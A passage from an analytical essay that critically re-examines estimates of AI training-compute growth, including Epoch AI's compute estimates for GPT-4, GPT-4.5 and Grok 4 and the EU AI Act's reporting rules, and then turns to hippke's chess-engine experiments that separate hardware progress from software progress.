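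Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or OpenAI had mixed two trends, one for ordinary research systems and one for a few far larger company projects that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. They favoured the second explanation because the ordinary systems grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2017, and the large projects seemed to reflect a jump in spending. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The exact boundary between the groups matters little, since three thresholds gave doubling times of 10.3 to 11.6 months for the large systems between 2016 and 2022.

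Neither explanation fully fits the table. Across all systems, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than in either half, which can't happen if one continuous line bends. The fitted line drops at the join, from about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017 to 5 × 10^19 at the start of the next segment. Removing the large-scale systems reduces this 20-fold drop to a fivefold one. The rest is most likely due to the list itself, which has twice as many systems for the later period, even though that period is a year shorter. Many of those systems must have been small for their time, so some of the apparent slowdown probably comes from a change in what the compilers included.

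This also complicates the claim in Sevilla and colleagues' summary that earlier analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace by about a factor of two. The criticism is fair for anyone who projected the 3.4-month doubling time into the 2020s, but less so for OpenAI's description of 2012 to 2017.

### The pull of the AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have an outsized effect on all these fits. In the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues compiled, AlphaGo Master (January 2017) used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) used twice as much as AlphaGo Master, and no system exceeded it until August 2021. The two systems made the 2018 trend line steeper because they were near the end of the series, but in a series that runs to 2022 they flatten the line for the large-scale group because they are near the start of that group.

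Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record-setting systems, those that used more compute than any before them. In their table, the doubling time from 2016 to 2022 is 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo systems and 7.5 months without them, although they give the first figure as a year in the text. Dropping the two systems lengthened the list of records from seven to nine, because later systems no longer had to beat AlphaGo Zero to qualify.

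In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates, up from 98. It found a clear slowdown in growth among frontier models around 2018, as the analyst Lohn had found in Epoch AI's data a year earlier. Epoch AI excluded the two AlphaGo systems as atypical because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. It estimated that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without them, or 3.3-fold with them.

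That comparison probably exaggerates their influence. Both figures are based on a line that changes slope in 2018 without a jump, but Epoch AI also fitted lines that allowed one.

| Growth per year after the break | Line bends | Line can jump |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Without them | 4.2-fold | 4.8-fold |

Epoch AI ranked the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra flexibility. The line with a jump scored better when the AlphaGo systems were included, and the line with a bend scored better when they were excluded. Choosing the better fit in each case gives 4.4-fold and 4.2-fold respectively, so most of the difference disappears. A jump is also a reasonable description because the AlphaGo systems were far above everything near them.

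### What counts as a frontier model

The 2024 update also changed the definition of a frontier model. Sevilla and colleagues had counted a system as large-scale if its training compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. Under that rule, adding small models to the dataset can turn a mid-sized model into a large-scale one. Epoch AI now counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

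On the same data for 2010 to May 2024, the new rule gives growth of 5.3-fold a year, compared with 3.7-fold under the old one. Compounded over a decade, that is a 36-fold difference. Epoch AI found that the choice of ten models barely affects the new result, since any cut-off from the top five to the top 20 gives between 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold. But this check covers only versions of the new rule, and switching from the old rule changed the result far more. For all notable models, the update found growth of 4.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of 5.9 months, close to the earlier result.

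The definition of "notable" has changed too. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the rules as of June 2026, sets the citation threshold at 5,000, while Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database's main page, still gives 1,000. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Other criteria include a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result and the judgement of Epoch AI's staff. The cost rule is a problem for a study of compute because it favours models that used a lot of it. Recent models are more likely to qualify through cost because they have had less time to collect citations, which would tend to steepen the trend for notable models. The frontier trend is less affected because its models are selected by compute in every year.

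Epoch AI has also checked the growth rate against its components. For frontier models since 2018, the product of the number of chips, their speed and the training time grew 4.3-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold for the recorded compute. The check is only partly independent, because some of the recorded compute figures come from the same hardware details. The product also leaves out utilisation, which rose by about 10% a year among the 22 models with data.

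Projections of training compute depend heavily on the trend chosen. Using only data from before June 2020, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Projected from GPT-3, those rates imply that the largest training run by December 2023 would use between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, projected from AlphaGo Zero, implies about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the Gemini Ultra estimate. OpenAI had warned that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, though it thought several more years were possible.

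The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It covers a different group of models from the earlier estimates, the five largest language models at any time, so it is not a direct update of the 5.3-fold figure. The closest match in the 2024 analysis is the rate for the ten largest language models after mid-2020, which was also fivefold.

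Epoch AI publishes the data and much of its code, so outsiders can test these rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) refitted the frontier trend using only the entries that Epoch AI considers accurate to within a factor of three. The remaining 47 models, from September 2010 to August 2024, gave a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 5.5. Epoch AI's own estimate for almost the same period was 5.3-fold growth a year, which is a doubling time of 5.0 months, so the less certain entries have little effect on the long-run rate.

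## Compute estimates for models whose developers publish no figure

Training-compute trends for recent years depend heavily on models whose developers never said how much compute they used. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer. Epoch AI calculated seven others by multiplying parameters by training data, and estimated 17 from hardware details, remarks about cost, test scores and comparisons with other models. It gave no figure for the remaining eight.

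### One reported input and two assumptions

The training compute of ImageGPT, an image-generating network that OpenAI announced in 2020, is fairly easy to estimate because OpenAI said that training took "roughly 2500 V100-days". Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a large company would have used that format by then. The V100 chip has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Other assumptions would give quite different estimates.

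| Number format and peak speed | 20% utilisation | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 5.4 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 32-bit, 1.57 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 6.8 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^21 |

The number format affects this estimate more than utilisation does, changing it eightfold. A 32-bit run would probably have reached a larger share of its lower peak, so 1.7 × 10^21 is a more plausible lower bound than 6.8 × 10^20. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, models trained before 2019 typically used 32 bits, which puts ImageGPT close to the changeover. Epoch AI now sorts models by format with the help of a language model, which misclassified 4% of a 192-model test set.

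Each entry in the database has a confidence grade that represents a 90% interval. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", so the top of a Speculative interval is almost a thousand times the bottom. An estimate still counts as Confident if utilisation is the only unknown. Doubt about the number format can lower it to Likely, and estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs are Speculative.

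These intervals are judgements about the inputs, not measured error rates. Each grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can have a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown.

### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

For the largest models, even the number of chip-days is uncertain. The table applies 30% to 50% utilisation, which Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, to the hardware figures available for three of these models. It uses 16-bit peak speeds of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the A100 and 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the H100.

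| Model | Hardware and time | Resulting compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s for 90 days | 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | 0.9 to 7 × 10^26 | 0.64 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 246 million H100-hours | 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute rely on secondhand figures. Patel and Wong (2023) published details of the model in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* and attributed them only to "many sources". According to summaries that circulated online, GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these two figures by six gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI calculated from hardware and training time. But both calculations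 depend on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones, so the agreement shows only that the leaked figures are consistent with one another.

Inflection AI provided another check when it said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 used the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10^24, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 the company had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much as its predecessor, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25. The disagreement is modest, but Inflection AI was a competitor and may have relied on the same leaks as the estimate.

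Epoch AI's documentation lists GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that grade means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower figure is only about twice the training compute of GPT-3, so the real uncertainty is surely smaller.

Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, from satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an unnamed third party's estimate. It says only that training "likely began in May, ended in September". It treated each range as a 10th to 90th percentile interval, and estimated cost from these inputs because it knew more about the cluster than about the training FLOP.

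The much lower figure in the last column comes from the list of 33 models, where Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from test scores. At 35% utilisation, 40,000 H100s would reach that total in 54 days, much less than the shortest duration in the hardware estimate. The midpoint of the hardware range, on a logarithmic scale, is four times higher than the figure from the list. Both estimates come from Epoch AI, but a reader who found only one would not know that they differ.

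Estimates based on satellite images can be too low or too high. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the company had to train across several. A count of chips at one site could therefore be too low. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but its largest disclosed run of 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An estimate that assumed the run used the whole cluster would have put the number of chips about three times too high.

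The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, starts from what is known about Grok 3, its predecessor, and adds assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. Epoch AI describes the company's public statements as "often vague". The estimated 246 million H100-hours equal 100,000 chips running for 102 days. To reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would need to average 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the typical range. Some 8-bit training could explain this, because the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits and Epoch AI counts all operations equally, regardless of precision.

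Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for accomplishing set goals, makes 57% utilisation harder to believe. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The model generates a lot of text during this stage, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for it in the main text of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest to ordinary training at 40%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the published figure.

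Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It got the same cost from rental prices as from the purchase price of the hardware plus electricity. The electricity estimate and both cost estimates depend on the same 246 million chip-hours, so they can't corroborate the compute estimate, though a metered electricity figure from the site could.

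Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for recent years, it would reach around 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, about ten times Grok 4's compute. Data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the absence of such a run from the record is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

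### Compute inferred from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model's training, the model's test scores offer some evidence of its training compute. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median estimate across tests. To limit the effect of algorithmic progress, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

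To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated them from the others.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
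| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that needs no information about the training run. But the test covers only models with published details. The closed models are probably more efficient, as Epoch AI says of several, so the method likely overestimates their compute.

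Developers rarely release information that could later test an outside estimate of a particular training run. The closest case to such a test is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the imputed figure is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI converted a very similar remark into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The imputed figure for the earlier model falls within that range, but so would one almost three times higher or lower. It is also unclear whether the estimate came before the remark.

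Imputed compute values can't be used to compare compute with performance, because they are derived from performance. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP. If a developer found a better method and its model scored 12 points higher than others trained with the same compute, imputation would produce an estimate ten times the model's true compute. A chart using that estimate would place the model exactly on the existing curve, which would hide the improvement in method and make the link between compute and performance look stronger than it is.

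Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these entries from such analyses, and its database has a field for filtering them out. They make up a large share of frontier models. Of the 25 models on the 10^25 list that have a numerical estimate, seven seem to have estimates based entirely on test scores, and two more, including Gemini Ultra, have estimates based partly on them. But excluding these models leaves a sample that consists mainly of models from more open developers. The GPQA comparison also omits many of the best performers of its time, such as OpenAI's o1, because they have no compute estimate.

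Imputing compute from benchmark scores can also distort trends over time, because it counts more efficient training as extra compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but got better results on many tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. A score-based method would wrongly estimate that GPT-5 used more training compute. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to "reasoning" models such as GPT-5, which also use extra compute when answering.

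### Power, chip sales and spending

Evidence about whole companies is better than evidence about individual models. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it used had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into computing capacity by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix NVIDIA sold, after an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. It divides the added power among the chip types, using the server power each needs, and expresses the total as the number of H100s with the same combined 8-bit speed. It estimates 1.74 million for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

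Reported spending gives a fairly independent check on the power-based estimates. OpenAI's cloud bills were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, very close to the power-based figure. But for the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed year-end capacity directly, whereas annual spending must be converted into a rate at a single date.

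The evidence is weaker for other companies. The main figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic has about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud spending is 42% of OpenAI's. The main difficulty in estimating Google DeepMind's compute is determining how much of Google's hardware the laboratory uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

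Chip sales are even less direct evidence of the compute used to train a model, partly because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two.

A developer's total computing capacity sets a ceiling on the size of a training run but doesn't reveal the size of any particular run. If all of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 had worked on one model for 90 days, at 40% of its 16-bit peak, the run would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. In practice, OpenAI also uses those chips to serve users and run experiments. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that figure for one month at a single site. An outsider who knows the site's capacity still can't tell whether it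 hosted one huge run or many small ones.

Final training runs take a small share of research compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that a model generates) and models that the companies never released. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are a partial test of the earlier OpenAI estimate. Both companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but the cost of their final runs is still an outside estimate. Removing one family of video models from MiniMax's total lowers its share from 22.6% to 12.2%.

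OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. If a single run received between 9.6% and 22.6% of that half for 90 days, it would have used 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the ceiling. But the percentages are averages over a year, and a company can give one run a much larger share for a few months. Run size can also fall while spending rises. OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

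### What regulators can see

Developers know their own chip-hours, parameters and training data, and the EU's AI Act requires them to give regulators some of this information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them estimate training compute from either hardware or the model's architecture. PPC Land reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. This is a much tighter margin than the factor of three allowed for outside estimates with the highest confidence grade. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, developers must also keep records of their method and notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

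Under the EU AI Act, developers give technical documentation to companies that build on their models and, on request, to the AI Office and national authorities. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the European Commission lists no similar duty to publish compute. Public knowledge of compute therefore depends on voluntary disclosures, financial filings and leaks.

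The difference matters most for models near the threshold. The imputed figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25, and an outsider can't tell whether the model is above the threshold. If Google's own estimate were 1.6 × 10^25 and accurate to 30%, the model would clearly be above it. The AI Office could also ask for the records behind the estimate and compare the hardware and architecture methods using real inputs.

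Records help less with runs that a developer never declared. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) treat both undeclared runs and the checking of declared ones as verification problems. They also say that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed.

Even if regulators published their figures, researchers couldn't simply add them to the historical series. The EU's count covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as PPC Land explains. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately and regards it as an open question whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. A developer that relied heavily on synthetic data could therefore report a much higher figure to the EU than the one in the historical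 series, with both figures correct by their own definitions.

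## Chess programs run on the computers of another decade

Rerunning an old chess program takes little computing power, unlike repeating a frontier training run. Chess programs, or engines, from the 1990s still work on modern computers. A modern engine limited to a fraction of a second of computation plays roughly as it would have on a slow machine from the 1990s. In 2020 and 2021, the LessWrong forum contributor hippke used both facts to separate progress in chess software from progress in hardware.

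Elo ratings measure playing strength. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

### Rating lists mix hardware with software

Volunteer groups have rated chess engines against one another since the 1980s. Grace (2013) used several of their lists in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and found that the best engines had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades. She estimated that hardware accounted for about half of this gain, but called the evidence very noisy.

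The record of chess engine ratings is noisy partly because the groups that publish them change their computers as well as the engines they test. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) doubled the speed of its processors and quadrupled the number of cores at about the time a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures the resulting jump as four years of ordinary progress in one step. Grace found that the average engine on the SSDF list gained 120 points, which must have come mostly from hardware, but also that two lists with unchanged hardware jumped when Deep Rybka 3 arrived. A change of method can also shift ratings, as in 2012, when the top engines on one list all lost about 200 points at once.

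### Stockfish 8 on a 486

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke tested how well Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016, would have played on older computers. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for some task but nobody has written good enough software.

Stockfish 8 played 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. To slow it down, hippke limited the number of positions it could examine. He then used old benchmarks to convert these limits to MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and lists of processors to match MIPS to calendar years. Stockfish 8 fell to 2850 Elo, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS. With the right software, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before he lost to IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer.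 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

The post put the error in compute at perhaps 20% and the error in the year at up to two years. These margins don't cover the weakest step, the assumption that MIPS predicts how fast a chess engine runs on a given chip.

### Christiano's two matches

In July 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a fuller experiment. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. An engine written for a fast machine may use methods that help only when it can examine millions of positions, so its advantage over an old engine depends on which machine they are compared on.

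Christiano therefore wanted two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. This result also includes the new engine's adaptation to modern hardware. If the new engine needed 1% of the old hardware's compute but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware's compute, adaptation would account for the difference between a factor of 100 and a factor of 10,000.

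When a reader pointed him to the 2020 post, Christiano said he would probably award hippke $1,000 for it. A larger prize would have required the second match, the raw data, instructions detailed enough for others to follow, and better controls for memory and stored endgame solutions. He also planned to invite criticism before paying the full $10,000.

### Working out the year again

A week or so later, hippke published *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* with sources, a test command and a table of results. The test started from a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8. The engine played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time, then that copy played another with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings. Subtracting each rating difference in turn gave a rating for each number of positions per move. To find the year for each rating, hippke used speeds that people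 had measured for Stockfish 8 on old computers instead of MIPS.

In the new chart, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while ordinary PC engines reached it in about 2006. The post describes the gap as about ten years at most, compared with about 15 in the earlier version, although the text of the 2020 post said slightly more than ten.

Readers can repeat the conversion from the table, which gives 2802 Elo at 68,300 positions per move and 2977 at 136,500. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives 68,300 × 2^(48/175), or about 83,000 positions per move, for 2850 Elo. The machine speed needed to search that many positions depends on the time allowed per move. The test assumed 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds per move, while tournament chess allows about three minutes.

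| Time for 83,000 positions | Speed needed (positions per second) | Approximate year of hardware | Years before PC engines reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 seconds | 3,700 | 1993 | 13 |
| 3 minutes | 460 | 1987 | 19 |
| 1 second | 83,000 | 1997 | 9 |

The first two years come from the post's benchmarks of 1,000 positions per second for a 386 from 1989 and 6,200 for a Pentium from 1995. The second is an extrapolation, since 460 positions per second is less than half the speed of the 386.

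Only the last row gives the published year. For the chart, hippke assumed 200,000 positions per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022. Steady exponential growth between those points, extended backwards, passes 83,000 in 1997. The chart therefore seems to treat positions per move as positions per second. If so, the gap was about 13 years at the faster pace and nearly 20 at tournament pace, so it didn't shrink to ten.

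The earliest date is hard to believe, though. When Stockfish's developers released version 11, they estimated that on a modern four-core processor it could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. By hippke's figure, such a processor searches 7.8 million positions per second, or 1.4 million in a thousandth of three minutes. That is 17 times 83,000, and it points to a Pentium of about 1995. The developers' figure is only an estimate, but the table's ratings are uncertain too, because engine lists compare engines with one another, and 2850 on such a list need not equal Kasparov's 2850 among humans.

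The starting rating contains a smaller mistake. It comes from CCRL, a volunteer group whose longer time control was 40 moves in 40 minutes on an Athlon processor. Simon noticed on 1 January 2020, in *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, that the group had relabelled this list as 40 moves in 15 minutes to suit a faster Intel chip. The post combines the old chip with the new time control, so it assumes 22.5 seconds per move instead of the 60 on which the rating was based. Doubling the time adds at most 14 Elo at that level in hippke's results, so the starting rating is only about 20 points too high.

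Sampling error is probably larger. Some steps in the table are based on only 100 games. Even if 70% of those games were draws, the 95% margin on each of these steps would be about ±37 Elo, and the errors accumulate from step to step. Successive halvings lowered the rating by 53, 175, 86 and 277 points, which is too uneven to be a property of the engine.

### Old engines on new computers

The next day, hippke took up the other half of Christiano's request in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Christiano had suggested Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, but Fritz versions from before 2001 can't communicate with modern testing software. hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a line of engines that had won a world title in 1992.

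Rebel played 1,000 games against Stockfish overnight and lost every one. A score of zero implies an infinite Elo gap, so the experiment showed that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much. hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games, based on older ratings 1,129 points apart, and calculated that ten draws would take 15 days on one processor core. The standard Elo formula gives about one draw in 333 games for that gap, so ten draws would take little more than two days.

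In a later run of 1,911 games on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which let hippke calculate a gap of 941 Elo, plus or minus 63. This is hard to reconcile with the first run. At the same rate, Rebel should have drawn about nine of the first 1,000 games, and the chance of no draws would be under one in 10,000. The two runs used different computers, and the published command for the first names Stockfish 14, while the second used Stockfish 13. Because hippke used no opening books (stored sequences of first moves), every game began from the same position, and many may have been near copies. All 18 draws came in games where Rebel played white.

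From the second run, hippke attributed 23% of the progress since 1994 to hardware and 77% to software. Rebel had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and subtracting 941 from Stockfish 13's 3630 gives it 2689 on the modern machine, a gain of 274. But the two published ratings come from different lists, 2415 from SSDF and 3630 from CCRL. Using SSDF's rating of 3544 for Stockfish 13 reduces Rebel's gain to 188 and the hardware share to 17%.

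The thinking times also differ. SSDF plays at tournament pace, whereas Rebel had about 2.1 seconds per move on the server. Judging by Stockfish's speed, each core was roughly 200 times faster than the Pentium, but Rebel had only about 1/85 of the time per move. It therefore got perhaps two or three times as much computation per move, while hippke assumed 200 times as much. The experiment barely tested how a large increase in computation would affect Rebel, so the 23% is not a usable estimate.

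### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

A second comparison matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021, which were close enough in strength for a real contest. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with a range of 30 to 35. Over the same years, good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. That gain was far smaller than the 400-fold increase over eight years that hippke had earlier assumed.

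Stockfish 3 closed 189 points of the gap when given eight times the compute. The two versions are 379 points apart on CCRL's list and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests. From these figures, hippke concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of progress and software explains the rest.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so measure only software progress. The 189 points from faster processors must be added to them. Total progress was then 568 points by CCRL's figure, with 33% from hardware, or 820 points by the team's figure, with 23% from hardware. The split is similar in doublings of compute, with five from software and three from hardware. The error also affects hippke's later claim that hardware's share falls from about 50% over ten years to about 22% over 25 years. The 50% figure leaves the hardware gain out of the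 total and the 22% figure includes it, so much of the apparent fall comes from the change of definition.

The two measurements are also hard to reconcile. Three doublings of compute closed 189 points of the gap, or 63 per doubling. The remaining two doublings must then have closed at least 190 points, or 95 per doubling, even though in hippke's other results each doubling adds less than the one before.

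The published command can't settle the matter because it uses Stockfish 14 instead of 13 and gives the new engine 20 seconds for 40 moves and the old one 10. The experiment requires giving the new engine less time. The command may be only an example of the format, since hippke says the times must vary over a wide range. But the post has no table of the matches played, so readers can't check the experiment, only run a similar one. In a reverse check of ten games, Stockfish 13 with 375,000 positions per move drew level with Stockfish 3 on 10 million, a factor of 27.

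### Why self-play inflates ratings

A 379-point lead predicts that Stockfish 13 would score 90% against Stockfish 3, and a 631-point lead predicts 97%. The Stockfish team tests new versions against old ones, while CCRL plays each engine against many others.

Versions of one engine share most of their code, so they tend to evaluate positions similarly and miss the same things. When one version searches slightly deeper, it finds everything the other finds and a little more, and wins a disproportionate share of the decisive games. The same improvement produces a smaller gain against a different engine, which has different weaknesses. Developers also keep the changes that do well against the previous version, which favours improvements that exploit that version's weaknesses. This bias accumulates when the gains over many versions are added together.

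The Stockfish 8 table has the same weakness, since hippke built it by playing the engine against slower copies of itself. If self-play exaggerated the rating differences as much as it did between versions 3 and 13, the true rating would fall more slowly as the machine slows down, and Stockfish 8 would need only about 23,000 positions to play at 2850. The 2020 experiment included other engines for calibration, so it may be less affected.

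Converting Elo into compute adds another uncertainty, because the Elo gained from doubling compute varies with the engine and the level of play. The table compares hippke's results with figures from an earlier experiment on the engine Houdini 3.

| Increase in positions per move | Elo gained by Stockfish 8 | Elo gained by Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 to 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| About 33,000 to 66,000 | 86 | 179 |
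| About 260,000 to 530,000 | 67 | 134 |
| About 1 million to 2 million | 35 | 93 |
| About 2 million to 4 million | 28 | 79 |

Some researchers use a constant rate anyway. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts a rating gap into a software efficiency factor with exp(gap / 143), based on the Stockfish team's tests of faster and slower play. Each doubling of the factor is therefore worth 99 points. For Stockfish 3 and 13, the formula gives a factor of 14 from CCRL's rating gap and 83 from the Stockfish team's own, while hippke measured 32. One good reason to prefer a direct match is that it needs no conversion.

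### Memory, short games and adaptation

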